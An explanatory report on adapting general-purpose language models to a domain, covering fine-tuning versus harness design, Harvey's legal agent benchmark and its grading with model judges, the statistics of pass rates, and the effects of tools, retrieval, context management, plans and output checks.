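# Adapting general-purpose language models to a domain: fine-tuning, harness engineering and dependence on model providers

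## What it means to adapt a general-purpose model to a domain

A language model is a program that takes text and produces a continuation. A general-purpose model, or general model for short, is a language model that its makers trained for no particular field and sell or release for any use. The same model can draft emails, write software and summarise medical records. Adapting such a model to a domain means changing the model, or the software around it, until it does one field's work well enough for people in that field to use. The domain can be as broad as law or medicine, or as narrow as one company's own software.

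Developers can adapt a general-purpose model to a domain by changing its weights, its harness or both. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets and that determine the probability of each possible output for a given input. The harness, which some writers call the "scaffold", is all the software around the model that builds its input, runs the operations it calls for, keeps a record of the work so far and determines when to stop. A lawyer who gets a good memo from such a system cannot tell by looking whether the weights or the harness made it good, and much of the argument about adaptation is over how much each contributes.

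### Weights, and who holds them

Models work on numbers, so software first splits text into tokens, integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. Each entry is usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's programming agent Codex, Bolin (2026) explains that the model then produces new tokens one after another, and software translates them back into text. Engineers call this inference. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can use in one inference call, including both input and output. A longer merger agreement therefore leaves less room for a memo about it.

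The weights come from training. In the first stage, called pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions of the next token. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Developing such a model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so law firms and hospitals start from one that someone else has developed.

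All training after that first run is called post-training. The provider, meaning the organisation that trains the model and sells access to it or releases its weights, does most of this. It trains the model on examples of good answers and also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights towards the attempts that score well. A later user can fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. The weights do not change between training runs. If a model processes a firm's contracts on Monday, it cannot draw on them on Tuesday unless someone has trained it on them or the harness supplies them again.

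Who may change the weights depends on how the provider distributes the model. Customers can use a closed model only through the provider's service, so they can build any harness around it but can fine-tune it only if the provider sells fine-tuning. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and train them further, within the terms of the licence.

### The harness and its loop

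On its own, a model turns text into text, so it cannot open a file or run a search. It can produce a tool call, which is structured output that names an operation and its inputs, such as "read this document". The harness then carries out the operation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, insist on distinguishing what a model proposes from what the harness executes, because a harness can reject a call, repair it or run it badly.

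A model and a harness together make an agent, which works in a loop. As Bolin describes it, the harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and its own instructions and sends it to the model. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user with no tool call.

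The model has no memory of the previous pass. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the interface to its Claude models is stateless, so the harness has to resend the instructions, the tool descriptions and all past actions at every turn. If each step adds *k* tokens, the *n*-th call sends *nk* tokens, and the first *n* calls send *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 in total. A hundred steps of 2,000 tokens produce a 200,000-token transcript, but the harness sends about ten million tokens in total. Providers reduce the cost by reusing computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, for which Anthropic charges a tenth of its normal input price.

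Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, put the whole arrangement into three lines of mathematics. A harness *h* is a triple of procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$. Given a model *m* and a task *x*, it starts from a state $s_0$ and goes through three steps again and again, as long as $T_h(s_t) = 0$. First the harness builds a context $c_t$ out of the current state:

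$$c_t = C_h(s_t)$$

Then the model responds to that context, and its response is the action $a_t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

Finally the harness executes the action, collects the resulting observation $o_t$ and updates the state:

$$(s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim U_h(\cdot \mid x, s_t, a_t)$$

The state $s_t$ holds everything the system must track at step *t*: the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the outside environment and the remaining budget. The model's weights define $\pi_m$, a probability distribution over responses given the context, and the action is a sample from $\pi_m$. $T_h$ is the stopping rule. The agent is the pair (*m*, *h*).

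The weights enter this loop in only one place, where they act on the context $c_t$, never on the state $s_t$. If the state contains a clause that $C_h$ leaves out of the context, that clause cannot affect the model's next output, and better weights do not change this.

Other definitions are narrower. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four elements, all active while the task runs: a loop, an interface to tools, management of the context, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. That excludes a plain chat window with no tools, as well as the software that scores an agent's work afterwards, which is confusingly called an "evaluation harness". *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) is more permissive and treats a single question and answer as the degenerate case of an agent, with one model call and no external action. The permissive definition is more useful for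 thinking about adaptation, since even a chat window comes with instructions that somebody wrote and can rewrite.

### One contract review, step by step

Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, published a set of legal test tasks in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one in which a buyer proposes to acquire a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million. Some of Crestview's contracts contain change-of-control provisions, which give the other party new rights if the company changes hands. A partner gives a short instruction to review the data room, assess the risk to the deal and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The data room holds eight material contracts along with other papers, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan, that may or may not matter.

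The testing company Vals AI runs Harvey's benchmark with a lightly modified version of Harvey's harness. According to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), this harness has six tools (read a file, write a file, edit a file, find files by name, search inside files, and run a shell command) and three "skills", which are packaged instructions and scripts for Word, PowerPoint and Excel files. A run of the Crestview task in this harness might go as follows.

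At the start, the state holds the partner's instruction and a folder of unread documents. $C_h$ puts the instruction and the tool descriptions into the context. The model will most likely first call a tool to list the folder; $U_h$ runs the call and adds the list of files to the state. On the next pass, the context contains that list, and the model calls a tool to read one of the contracts. At some point in the many steps that follow, the harness returns the text of a licence from a company called Pinnacle, under which exclusive rights become non-exclusive after a change of control. The harness doesn't mark this term as important, so whether the model identifies it as a risk to the deal depends on the weights.

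The harness determines whether the clause is still in the model's context when it writes the memo, dozens of steps later. Contracts are long, and the history can outgrow the context window. When that happens, the current version of Vals AI's harness replaces the older history with a summary, a process called compaction, whereas the earlier version failed. If the summary omits the Pinnacle clause, the model has to retrieve the licence again or the memo will leave the clause out.

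Eventually the model writes the memo to a file and calls a tool named "finish", and $T_h$ ends the run. If the model stopped without calling "finish", the run used to end there, and any half-written memo went to the graders. The engineers changed the harness so that it now sends the model a reminder instead. The graders check the Crestview memo against 57 pass-or-fail criteria, and the task counts as complete only if the memo passes all of them.

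Gemini 4 Argon, the Google model that topped Vals AI's table in November 2026, used 6.9 million tokens and 29 minutes per task.

### The ladder of interventions

Someone who finds the Crestview memo wanting has roughly six kinds of remedy, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Intervention | What it can change | In the contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How the instructions put the task to the model | Ask for a severity rating for every contract |
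| Retrieval: searching a document store and placing what turns up in the input | Which facts the model has in front of it | Supply the firm's memos on similar deals |
| Tools and control flow | What the system can do, and which errors it catches | Block "finish" until the memo covers all eight contracts |
| Low-rank adapter: a small add-on trained on examples, with the original weights fixed | The model's habits of form, style and routine judgement | Produce the firm's memo format without being told |
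| Reinforcement learning | How the model goes about a long task | Open the peripheral files, recheck the totals |
| Continued pre-training: further training on large amounts of domain text | The domain knowledge and vocabulary in the weights | Recognise a clause common in one country and rare elsewhere |

In their survey of agent design, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain why engineers move beyond prompting. A prompt can express a task more clearly, but it cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks or keep track of a situation that changes during the work. Retrieval supplies the knowledge, but it only feeds information forward and cannot detect when a run has gone off course. With tools, checks and retries, the harness receives the results of each action and can act on them. Training can then move some of this behaviour, such as planning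 and recovery from errors, into the model's weights.

The table is only roughly in order of cost. A long automated search for a better harness may well cost more than training a small adapter, and reinforcement learning can train either an adapter or the whole model. The division between the top three rows and the bottom three is clearer. Prompts, retrieval and tools leave the model's weights unchanged, so they work with closed models, and most of the effort carries over when a better model comes out. An adapter fits only the model it was trained on. A firm that uses any of the methods in the bottom three rows has to decide, at each new release, whether to pay for the training again.

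### A weak claim and a strong one

People who sell or build specialised systems often say that adaptation is what makes general models useful. The claim comes in two strengths.

The weak form of the claim is that a general model nearly always needs some adaptation before it can do a domain's work. If any harness counts as adaptation, this is true by definition, since no bare model can open a data room. If adaptation means work specific to the domain, the claim could be false. Vals AI's legal harness, for example, contains very little law, and its tools and skills would serve an accountant just as well. The better argument for the weak form is that some tasks require information that no amount of general training would put into the weights. *Extending Harvey’s Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must answer the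 other side's changes to a services agreement. The right answer depends on the company's playbook of acceptable terms and on concessions recorded in emails, so somebody has to get these into the context.

The strong form of the claim is that adaptation contributes more to the result than the choice of general model. Its best-developed version concerns only harnesses. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks, changing the harness often affects scores at least as much as switching between leading models of comparable ability. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. As evidence, they cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. Six leading models in one standard harness scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other, while moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Anthropic's Claude Code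 raised its score by 9.5 points.

This holds largely because the models compared are of similar ability, so the choice among them cannot matter very much. When models differ more in ability, the choice of model can matter more than the harness. Anthropic tested its models on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and had them summarise their own history as they went. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large a budget it had for this, while in the same setup Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Wang and colleagues also found that the model accounted for more of the variation in scores than the harness did on their medical tasks, though they tested mid-sized open-weight models rather than the leading ones.

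Anthropic also concludes that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated, which weakens the case for the strong form over time. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context window filled, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that cleared the window. Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, so the resets were no longer needed. If this is typical, the next general-purpose model will bring some of the gains that adaptation provides today.

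### Three questions for anyone adapting a model

Anyone who adapts a general-purpose model to a domain, or judges that work, needs to know how to do it, where the gains come from, and who ends up dependent on whom.

Legal work in 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of training from those of the harness. Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) reports that an open model went from fully completing 0% of Harvey's held-out tasks to 5.0% after an automated loop rewrote the code around it, leaving its weights unchanged. Harvey also post-trained Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to make a legal model named Tenet. Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out tasks as the original, a gain of 9 percentage points. But it also comes with harness improvements, so the training may not account for the whole gain.

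Harvey can keep its copy of Kimi K3's weights, but it depends on Moonshot AI for the next version and has no say in whether the company releases it. Harvey has also published more than 1,200 tasks with about 75,000 grading criteria, and it invites the providers of general models to use them to improve their models at legal work.

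## Measuring performance on the domain's own work

To find out whether a change to a prompt, a tool or a model's weights helped, developers build a test from the domain's own work. They collect real tasks, have experts write down what a good result must contain, hold some tasks back and choose a grader. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), the source of the Crestview task, is a useful example because anyone can inspect its public part and several outside companies have run it.

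### Tasks and rubrics

Grupen and colleagues began with client matters that practising lawyers had handled and split them into tasks a partner would give an associate. Each task has an instruction of about fifty words and a closed set of files. Harvey expanded the collection with software that generates documents and scenarios, so the matters resemble real ones but at least some of the documents are invented. The first release covered 24 practice areas. Mercor, a data company that also runs the benchmark, now lists 1,749 public tasks on its *Harvey LAB* page, including in-house contracting work.

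A rubric breaks down what a partner would check into pass-or-fail criteria. Crestview's rubric has four to nine criteria for each of nine legal issues, covering the facts, the severity rating, the financial exposure and the recommended action. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which tested a legal agent on the full public set, reports a median of 57 criteria per task and a range from 23 to 194. Harvey gives an average of 50 for tasks of this design, and the calculations below use that figure.

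Narrow criteria make grading repeatable. Two graders may disagree about whether a memo is thorough, but they will rarely disagree about whether its executive summary gives a total contract value of $43.2 million, a LAB criterion that *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) quotes. That study compared rubrics written by a language model with Harvey's own and found that the model was weaker at ranking possible criteria than at generating them. It held out only four tasks, so the result is tentative. If it holds, experts could save time by having a model draft the criteria, but they would still need to choose which ones to use.

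Harvey also keeps 120 tasks private, five from each practice area, and uses them for official scores. A team with only one collection of tasks has to divide it. Splitting LAB at random can put near-copies in different sets, because its makers drew several tasks from a single matter. The *CS224R Final Writeup*, a Stanford student project, kept related tasks together when it divided LAB's 1,251 public tasks into sets of 875, 188 and 188.

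### The grader

Grading one run of 120 tasks, with 50 criteria per task, takes 6,000 verdicts, far too many for lawyers to give every time a developer changes something. Harvey uses language models as judges instead. According to Vals AI's description of the protocol, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each grade all the work, and the final score is the average of their all-pass rates.

*GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet work, lets its judge open the input file and run code to check a claim, but instructs it not to credit content that the response lacks. The judge must also write out its reasoning before each verdict and tie every failure to a specific part of the response, which makes its mistakes easier for a person to find.

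Before relying on a judge, developers should compare its verdicts with those of experts, as *Legal Research Bench* (2026) did with attorneys. Even a small error rate matters when a memo must meet every criterion to pass. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of satisfied criteria at random, a flawless memo graded on 50 criteria has a 61% chance of passing (0.99<sup>50</sup>). A check of a few dozen verdicts would probably miss an error rate that low, and even 300 verdicts without a mistake are barely enough to rule it out with 95% confidence.

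Developers can also test a grader by giving it deliberately bad work. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, using a test of extracting trade records. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones, and an empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648. On the same benchmark, a script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, against 97.5 for two leading models. An empty memo would probably score low on LAB because its rubrics contain the right answers, but the check still takes little effort.

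Benchmarks can also contain ordinary errors. Vals AI found that Harvey's judges could not read tracked changes in Word files, so they could not properly grade edits to a contract. Vals AI fixed the bug. Harvey later removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private set. If each belonged to a different task, no system could have passed more than 86% of the tasks before then.

### Mean scores and all-pass rates

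Let task *i* have $c_i$ criteria, of which a system passes $p_i$. Over *N* tasks, the two usual metrics are

$$\text{mean score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{c_i}, \qquad \text{all-pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[p_i = c_i].$$

Some studies instead pool all the criteria, as *RRSI* (2026) does in its LAB experiments, so a task with 194 criteria counts about eight times as much as one with 23. Studies also differ in how they score unfinished work. *RRSI* marks every criterion as failed when a document is missing, as a client who received no memo would, whereas *GDP.xlsx* excludes attempts that end in an error or run past 60 minutes.

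Grupen and colleagues chose the all-pass rate because a report that finds eight of ten risks is "materially incomplete" rather than 80% useful. A missing risk might change the price of the deal. But the metric is very sensitive to small differences in the pass rate on individual criteria. If a system passed each of 50 criteria independently with probability *q*, its all-pass rate would be $q^{50}$. Raising *q* from 0.95 to 0.98 would then raise the all-pass rate from about 8% to about 36%.

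Real systems do better than this formula predicts. Fireworks, a company that trains and hosts open-weight models, ran several models on 100 LAB tasks. The table compares the formula's predictions with Fireworks' results and those of the current leader on Vals AI's leaderboard.

| Model | Tester | Criteria passed | Predicted all-pass | Actual all-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Fireworks | 91.1% | 0.9% | 14% |
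| GLM 5.1 | Fireworks | 89.2% | 0.3% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | Fireworks | 89.2% | 0.3% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vals AI | 96.3% | 15% | 27.1% |

The formula fails mainly because failures cluster. A model that overlooks the Pinnacle licence will probably also miss its severity rating and recommended action, so one oversight leads to several failed criteria in a single task without affecting other tasks. Tasks also differ in difficulty and length, and a system can pass the easy, short ones in full while failing many criteria on the rest. Uneven difficulty within a task has the opposite effect, because one criterion that the system can never meet rules out a full pass, however well it does on the other 49.

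The two metrics therefore suit different purposes. In *Legal Research Bench*, removing Claude Opus 4.8's tools cut its weighted score from 85.4% to 63.0% and its all-pass rate more sharply, from 42.9% to 8.7%. A firm deciding whether to send out work without a full review needs the all-pass rate, but a developer with a weak system learns little from it. When Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, first ran LAB in July 2026, 13 of the 28 models it tested passed no tasks, so only the share of criteria passed distinguished them.

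### How much of a score is chance

Give a system 1 for each task it passes and 0 for each it fails. If the tasks are a random sample of the relevant work, and the system would pass a share *p* of all such work, each result has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent results divides the variance by *n*, so the standard error of the pass rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

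If a system passes 14 of 100 tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is 3.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 7% to 21%. When two systems are tested on separate samples, the variances of their pass rates add. With 100 tasks in each sample, the standard error of the difference between 14% and 11% is 4.7 points, which is larger than the 3-point difference.

If one system passes 11% of 100 tasks, a second system would have to pass about 21% for the difference to be significant at the conventional 5% level. For a 100-task test to detect an improvement four times out of five, the second system's true pass rate would have to be about 26%. Detecting a true rise from 11% to 14% equally reliably would take about 1,900 tasks per system, more than the whole public LAB contains.

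Comparing two systems on the same tasks helps, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the first system alone passes *b* tasks and the second alone passes *c*, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with standard error

$$SE_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, pairing reduces the standard error of that three-point gap from 4.7 points to 2.6. Even with pairing, a gain of fewer than six tasks on a single run of 100 cannot reach the 5% significance level. If the two systems were equally good, each task on which their results differed would be equally likely to favour either one. Five such tasks would all favour the same system 6% of the time, and six would do so 3% of the time. The four-task gain that Fireworks reports for fine-tuning therefore does not reach the 5% level.

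Repeated runs remove another part of the noise. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the system passes task *i* on any one attempt. With *k* attempts at each of *n* tasks,

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(q_i) + \frac{\overline{q_i(1-q_i)}}{k}\right],$$

where the bar denotes the average over tasks. Extra attempts shrink only the second term, which comes from the system's own inconsistency. The first comes from the choice of tasks, and only more tasks reduce it. *GDP.xlsx* allows up to five attempts at each of its 70 tasks and so gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)/70}$ as an upper bound on its error. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists three to five repeats for many tests but only one for LAB. Cost may be the reason: Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort costs $39.84 per LAB task, or nearly $4,800 for one pass through the private set.

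Scores based on the share of points earned can separate systems more finely. *LexRubric* (2026), a test of Chinese legal tasks, compared 18 models on 20,000 random resamples of its tasks. After correction for multiple comparisons, 141 of the 153 pairs of models differed significantly.

Rankings within small groups of tasks can be especially unreliable. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, found a different leader in each of three groups of practice areas and concluded that the best legal systems would use several models. But the best model passed only 7.1% of tasks overall. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 120 tasks, or 40 per group. At that pass rate, a model would pass about three tasks in each group, so a difference of one or two tasks could have changed the order.

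### One model, several scores

Sampling error cannot explain all the differences between reported scores. Moonshot AI's page Kimi (2026) reports that its Kimi K3 model scored 26.7% on LAB when tested by Artificial Analysis. Harvey and Fireworks report 10.8% for the same model, citing Vals AI. Both testers used a private set of 120 tasks, so the scores correspond to 32 and 13 passes. The gap is more than three times the standard error of the difference, treating the two sets as independent samples.

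Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) lists the differences from Harvey's original set-up. Artificial Analysis used its own harness, which compacts the history, and wrote simpler prompts. It required exact filenames and left out Harvey's scripts for making Word and PowerPoint files. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

Missing scripts and strict filenames should lower scores if anything. Compaction could raise them, but K3 still reached only 12.92% on the repaired tasks with Vals AI's current harness, which also has compaction. The difference in judges is therefore a likely cause of the gap. If Vals AI's judges independently failed 1.8% of the criteria that Gemini passed, 26.7% would fall to 10.8%, because the chance of still passing all 50 criteria would be 0.982<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.40. Giving both sets of judges the same memos would test this explanation.

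Scores from one tester can also stop being comparable over time. Those in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* are not comparable with those from July. The benchmark uses three judges and gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second there with 15.0%, but twelfth in Vals AI's ranking with a slightly higher score of 16.25%.

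Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined this problem across 22 benchmarks of agents. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the squared correlation between observed scores and the scores that would persist across similar tasks and harnesses. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed harness, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. For the underlying models, the range was 0.15 to 0.84. As the number of tasks on one benchmark grows without limit, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

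$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance due to model–harness interaction (some models suit some harnesses better than others) and $n_a$ the number of harnesses. More tasks do nothing to the second term in the denominator. Even infinitely many would have raised reliability by only about 0.10 in their data.

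A test of complete systems ranks products well, which makes it fairly useful to someone choosing one. Someone measuring an adaptation should run the original and the adapted system with the same harness, judges and version of the tasks. Harvey did not quite do this for its Tenet model. It ran Tenet itself but compared the result with Vals AI's score for K3.

### Leaks, padding and blind spots

Because anyone can train on LAB's public tasks, a new general model may score well on them partly from memory. Private tasks prevent this only if developers don't use the results to guide their decisions. During one training run, Fireworks continuously measured the mean score on its 100 test tasks. If a developer uses such scores to pick the best saved version, that version's score will tend to be too high. Among ten equally good versions with independent errors, the highest score would on average be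 1.5 standard errors above the true level, or about five points of all-pass rate on 100 tasks. Versions tested on the same tasks share some of their error, so the real bias is smaller. Developers can avoid it by testing the chosen version once, at the end, on a third set of tasks.

Rubrics can also reward padding, because a list of things a memo must contain gives the writer no reason to leave out what is doubtful. On Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard, Muse Spark 1.3 passes 96.0% of criteria, the highest share among the fifteen leading entries, but it averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scores only 8.9%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 passes fewer criteria, 94.4%, but leads with a score of 20.8% because it averages only 0.03 material hallucinations per task. In Harvey's studies with lawyers, hallucinations were a primary factor in which work the lawyers preferred, so checking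 for them brings the test closer to its users' judgement. Other remedies address length directly. Artificial Analysis adjusts its scores for length on HealthBench, a medical test, and Harvey slightly favours concise documents during training.

A judge model may make the same mistakes as the model it grades, especially if both come from one provider. If both misread the same kind of clause, the judge will pass a memo that contains the error. Criteria written by experts reduce this risk by stating the answer in advance, but many still leave the judge to decide whether an explanation is adequate. Artificial Analysis averages the scores of judges from three providers and reports little tendency for them to favour their own models. Averaging does not correct a mistake that all three make, so experts still have to read a sample of the work.

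A public benchmark may differ from the work a firm does. *Legal Research Bench* includes only questions with objective answers, because all-pass grading requires them, so it leaves out negotiation, client counselling and judgement under uncertainty. LAB agents produce finished documents, but they work from a closed set of files. Thomson Reuters (2026), a competitor of Harvey, objects that scores based only on binary criteria can hide failures such as citing a real authority that does not support the point. A better rubric could catch that failure, but only if its writer anticipated it.

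A firm can turn its own finished matters into tasks and draw on the partners' corrections to write the rubrics, but it may have only a few dozen suitable matters. On 40 tasks, an all-pass rate of 14% has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, so the firm will learn more by comparing the share of criteria each system passes on each task.

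## Building the harness

A firm with a test built from its own work can start improving its system without changing the model's weights. The first harness can be just the loop from the Crestview example, a few tools and a page of instructions. Developers then add parts when failed runs show they are needed, roughly in the order below. Each part prevents one kind of failure and can cause others. Guo and colleagues report that OpenAI's account of harness engineering lists much the same parts: what the model observes, which actions it can take, the sandbox they run in, how context is managed and the loops that verify results.

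### Instructions and domain documents

Instructions prevent mistakes that an agent makes when it lacks local conventions. No general model has been trained on how a particular firm rates risk or who will read its memos. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, describes the usual fix: when an agent breaks a convention, the engineer adds it to a standing instruction file. Short rules belong in that file, while long documents, such as a negotiation playbook, can stay on disk for the agent to open when a task needs them. Stable instructions should come first and anything that changes between steps last, to keep the provider's discount for unchanged text.

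Added text can also lower a model's performance, and it is hard to predict by how much from reading the prompt. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) used software to search for harmless-looking additions that would lower a model's score on competition mathematics. Adding a few unrelated facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score from 76% to 10%. The model began ending most responses with the placeholder from the answer template instead of an answer. Ordinary irrelevant text will rarely do this much damage, since the software was searching for the worst case.

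The evidence against long prompts is weaker than it looks. In *SWE-Bench Mobile*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried twelve prompts on 50 app-development tasks and concluded that complex ones hurt performance, because four detailed prompts each completed two tasks (4%) and the plain one completed five (10%). That gap is only three tasks, and all four detailed prompts passed more of the individual tests than the plain one did.

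### Retrieval

Retrieval supplies the model with the facts it needs from the firm's files. An agent can list and read everything in the Crestview data room, but a firm's archive of past deals is too large for that.

Retrieved text can mislead a model as well as inform it. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave models solved problems to consult while they worked on 200 olympiad-level ones. Supplying the most similar solved problem lowered GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 28.8% to 24.5%, while supplying five raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 28.6% to 37.1%. In separate classification tests, using all the available labelled examples instead of 32 lowered accuracy on seven of nine datasets. A firm therefore has to test retrieval with the model that will use it. It should also attach a date and a source to every passage, or the model may copy a memo's conclusion after a later judgment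 has superseded it.

### Tools

Tools determine what the agent can do and what it gets back. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) is the best-known early measurement of their effect. Its harness replaced the ordinary command line with a few simple commands that searched and returned a short list of results, showed 100 lines of a file, or replaced a range of lines. It also rejected edits that contained syntax errors. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 12.47% of the 2,294 software issues in SWE-bench.

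This result and the previous best of 3.8% came from different models, though retellings often attribute the gap between them to the interface. The earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote one answer from retrieved files and could not act on feedback. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% that way. Comparing SWE-agent with an agent that had only the command line isolates the effect of the tools. On a 300-task subset, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with SWE-agent and 11.0% with the command line alone. The paper reports a larger difference of 10.7 points because it compares SWE-agent, which had a worked demonstration in its prompt, with a command-line agent that had none.

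A badly designed tool can be worse than none. Without any special search tool, the model scored 15.7%. When it had a search tool that showed results one at a time, it tended to page through every match until it ran out of budget, and the score fell to 12.0%. On 300 tasks, the standard error of a score near 18% is 2.2 points, so the gap between 15.7% and 18.0% could easily be chance, but the drop to 12.0% is less likely to be.

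Wang and colleagues tested the next three parts one at a time. They built MH-Lab, a small harness in which they could switch off direct tool access, context management or planning without changing anything else. Two open-weight models each attempted 107 medical tasks three times. The tasks involved calculating clinical scores, finding a fact in a long patient history, processing clinical data, and working through hospital and insurer web pages. The table gives each model's score with the full harness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the change when each mechanism was switched off. Bold marks changes whose 95% interval excludes zero.

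| Model and condition | Calculation | Patient history | Data processing | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, full harness | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Tools behind a search step | 0.00 | **−0.14** | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| No context management | +0.01 | **−0.12** | −0.04 | **−0.39** |
| No planning | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, full harness | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
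| Tools behind a search step | **−0.04** | −0.06 | −0.04 | **−0.15** |
| No context management | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.02 | **−0.17** |
| No planning | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.02 | **−0.18** |

Developers hide tools behind a search step because every tool description takes up context in every call. In MH-Lab, the model had to search for a tool and then run it through a second, generic tool. Both models usually found the right tool but then called it directly by name, which the harness rejected. Qwen did this in 95 of 96 calculation runs and used three times as many tokens for the same score. The remedy is to make a tool directly callable once the model has found it.

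Hermes, a harness in actual use, showed a similar effect. Turning off its tool search raised Qwen's score on 12 web tasks from 0.17 to 0.50, or from two tasks to six. MH-Lab had only 21 file and browser tools, so hiding them behind tool search could not save much. A harness with several hundred tools might still benefit from it.

### Context management

Context management prevents a long run from outgrowing the model's context window. The harness can drop old material, shorten it or replace it with a summary. SWE-agent solved 18.0% of tasks when it reduced all but the last five tool results to one line each, compared with 15.0% when it kept the full history.

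In MH-Lab, summaries made the largest difference on the web tasks. Without them, 67 of Qwen's 72 runs exceeded the context limit and it lost nearly all of its score. Wang and colleagues had set that limit at 65,536 tokens so that summarising would happen often. When they tested off-the-shelf harnesses with the models' full context windows, summarising happened in only 2–5% of runs. A firm whose tasks fit comfortably in the window will gain little from elaborate compaction.

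Because a summary can omit the one clause that matters, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a separate record of key facts with their dates and source locations, so the agent can go back to the original. A smaller drawback of compaction is that it rewrites the earlier part of the prompt, so the provider's discount for unchanged text no longer applies to that part on the next call.

### Plans and state files

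A plan prevents an agent from losing track of unfinished work. MH-Lab provides a tool for updating the plan and shows the current plan to the model at every turn. Without the plan, GPT-OSS-120B stopped much sooner on web tasks. Its median run fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and it completed almost none of the tasks. Qwen's scores barely changed, but the number of calculation runs that ended without a valid answer rose from 24 to 47 out of 96.

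A plan stored in a file also survives compaction, and a person can read it afterwards. For a contract review, the plan might list all eight contracts with a status for each.

Agents use more tokens with a plan because it keeps them working. With a plan, GPT-OSS-120B used about five times as many tokens on the web tasks as it did without one. An agent can also persist with a bad plan. In *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, Trivedy (2026) found runs in which an agent tried small variations of the same broken approach more than ten times. Trivedy's team at LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, added a counter that suggests a new approach after repeated edits to one file.

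### Checks on the output

Agents often stop before their work is correct. In LangChain's traces, the most common failure was that the agent wrote a solution, reread its code, found it satisfactory and finished without running a test. Trivedy's team added a step that intercepts the agent before it exits and reminds it to compare its work with the task.

A stricter harness runs the check itself. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, describe a harness for very small models that inspects the output files and does not let the run end if they fail. On 18 tasks not used to design the harness, switching off five of its six completion checks lowered the score by 0.152 (95% interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction in the prompt did not close the gap. This is good evidence for enforcing a rule in code when code can test it, although larger models may follow written instructions more reliably.

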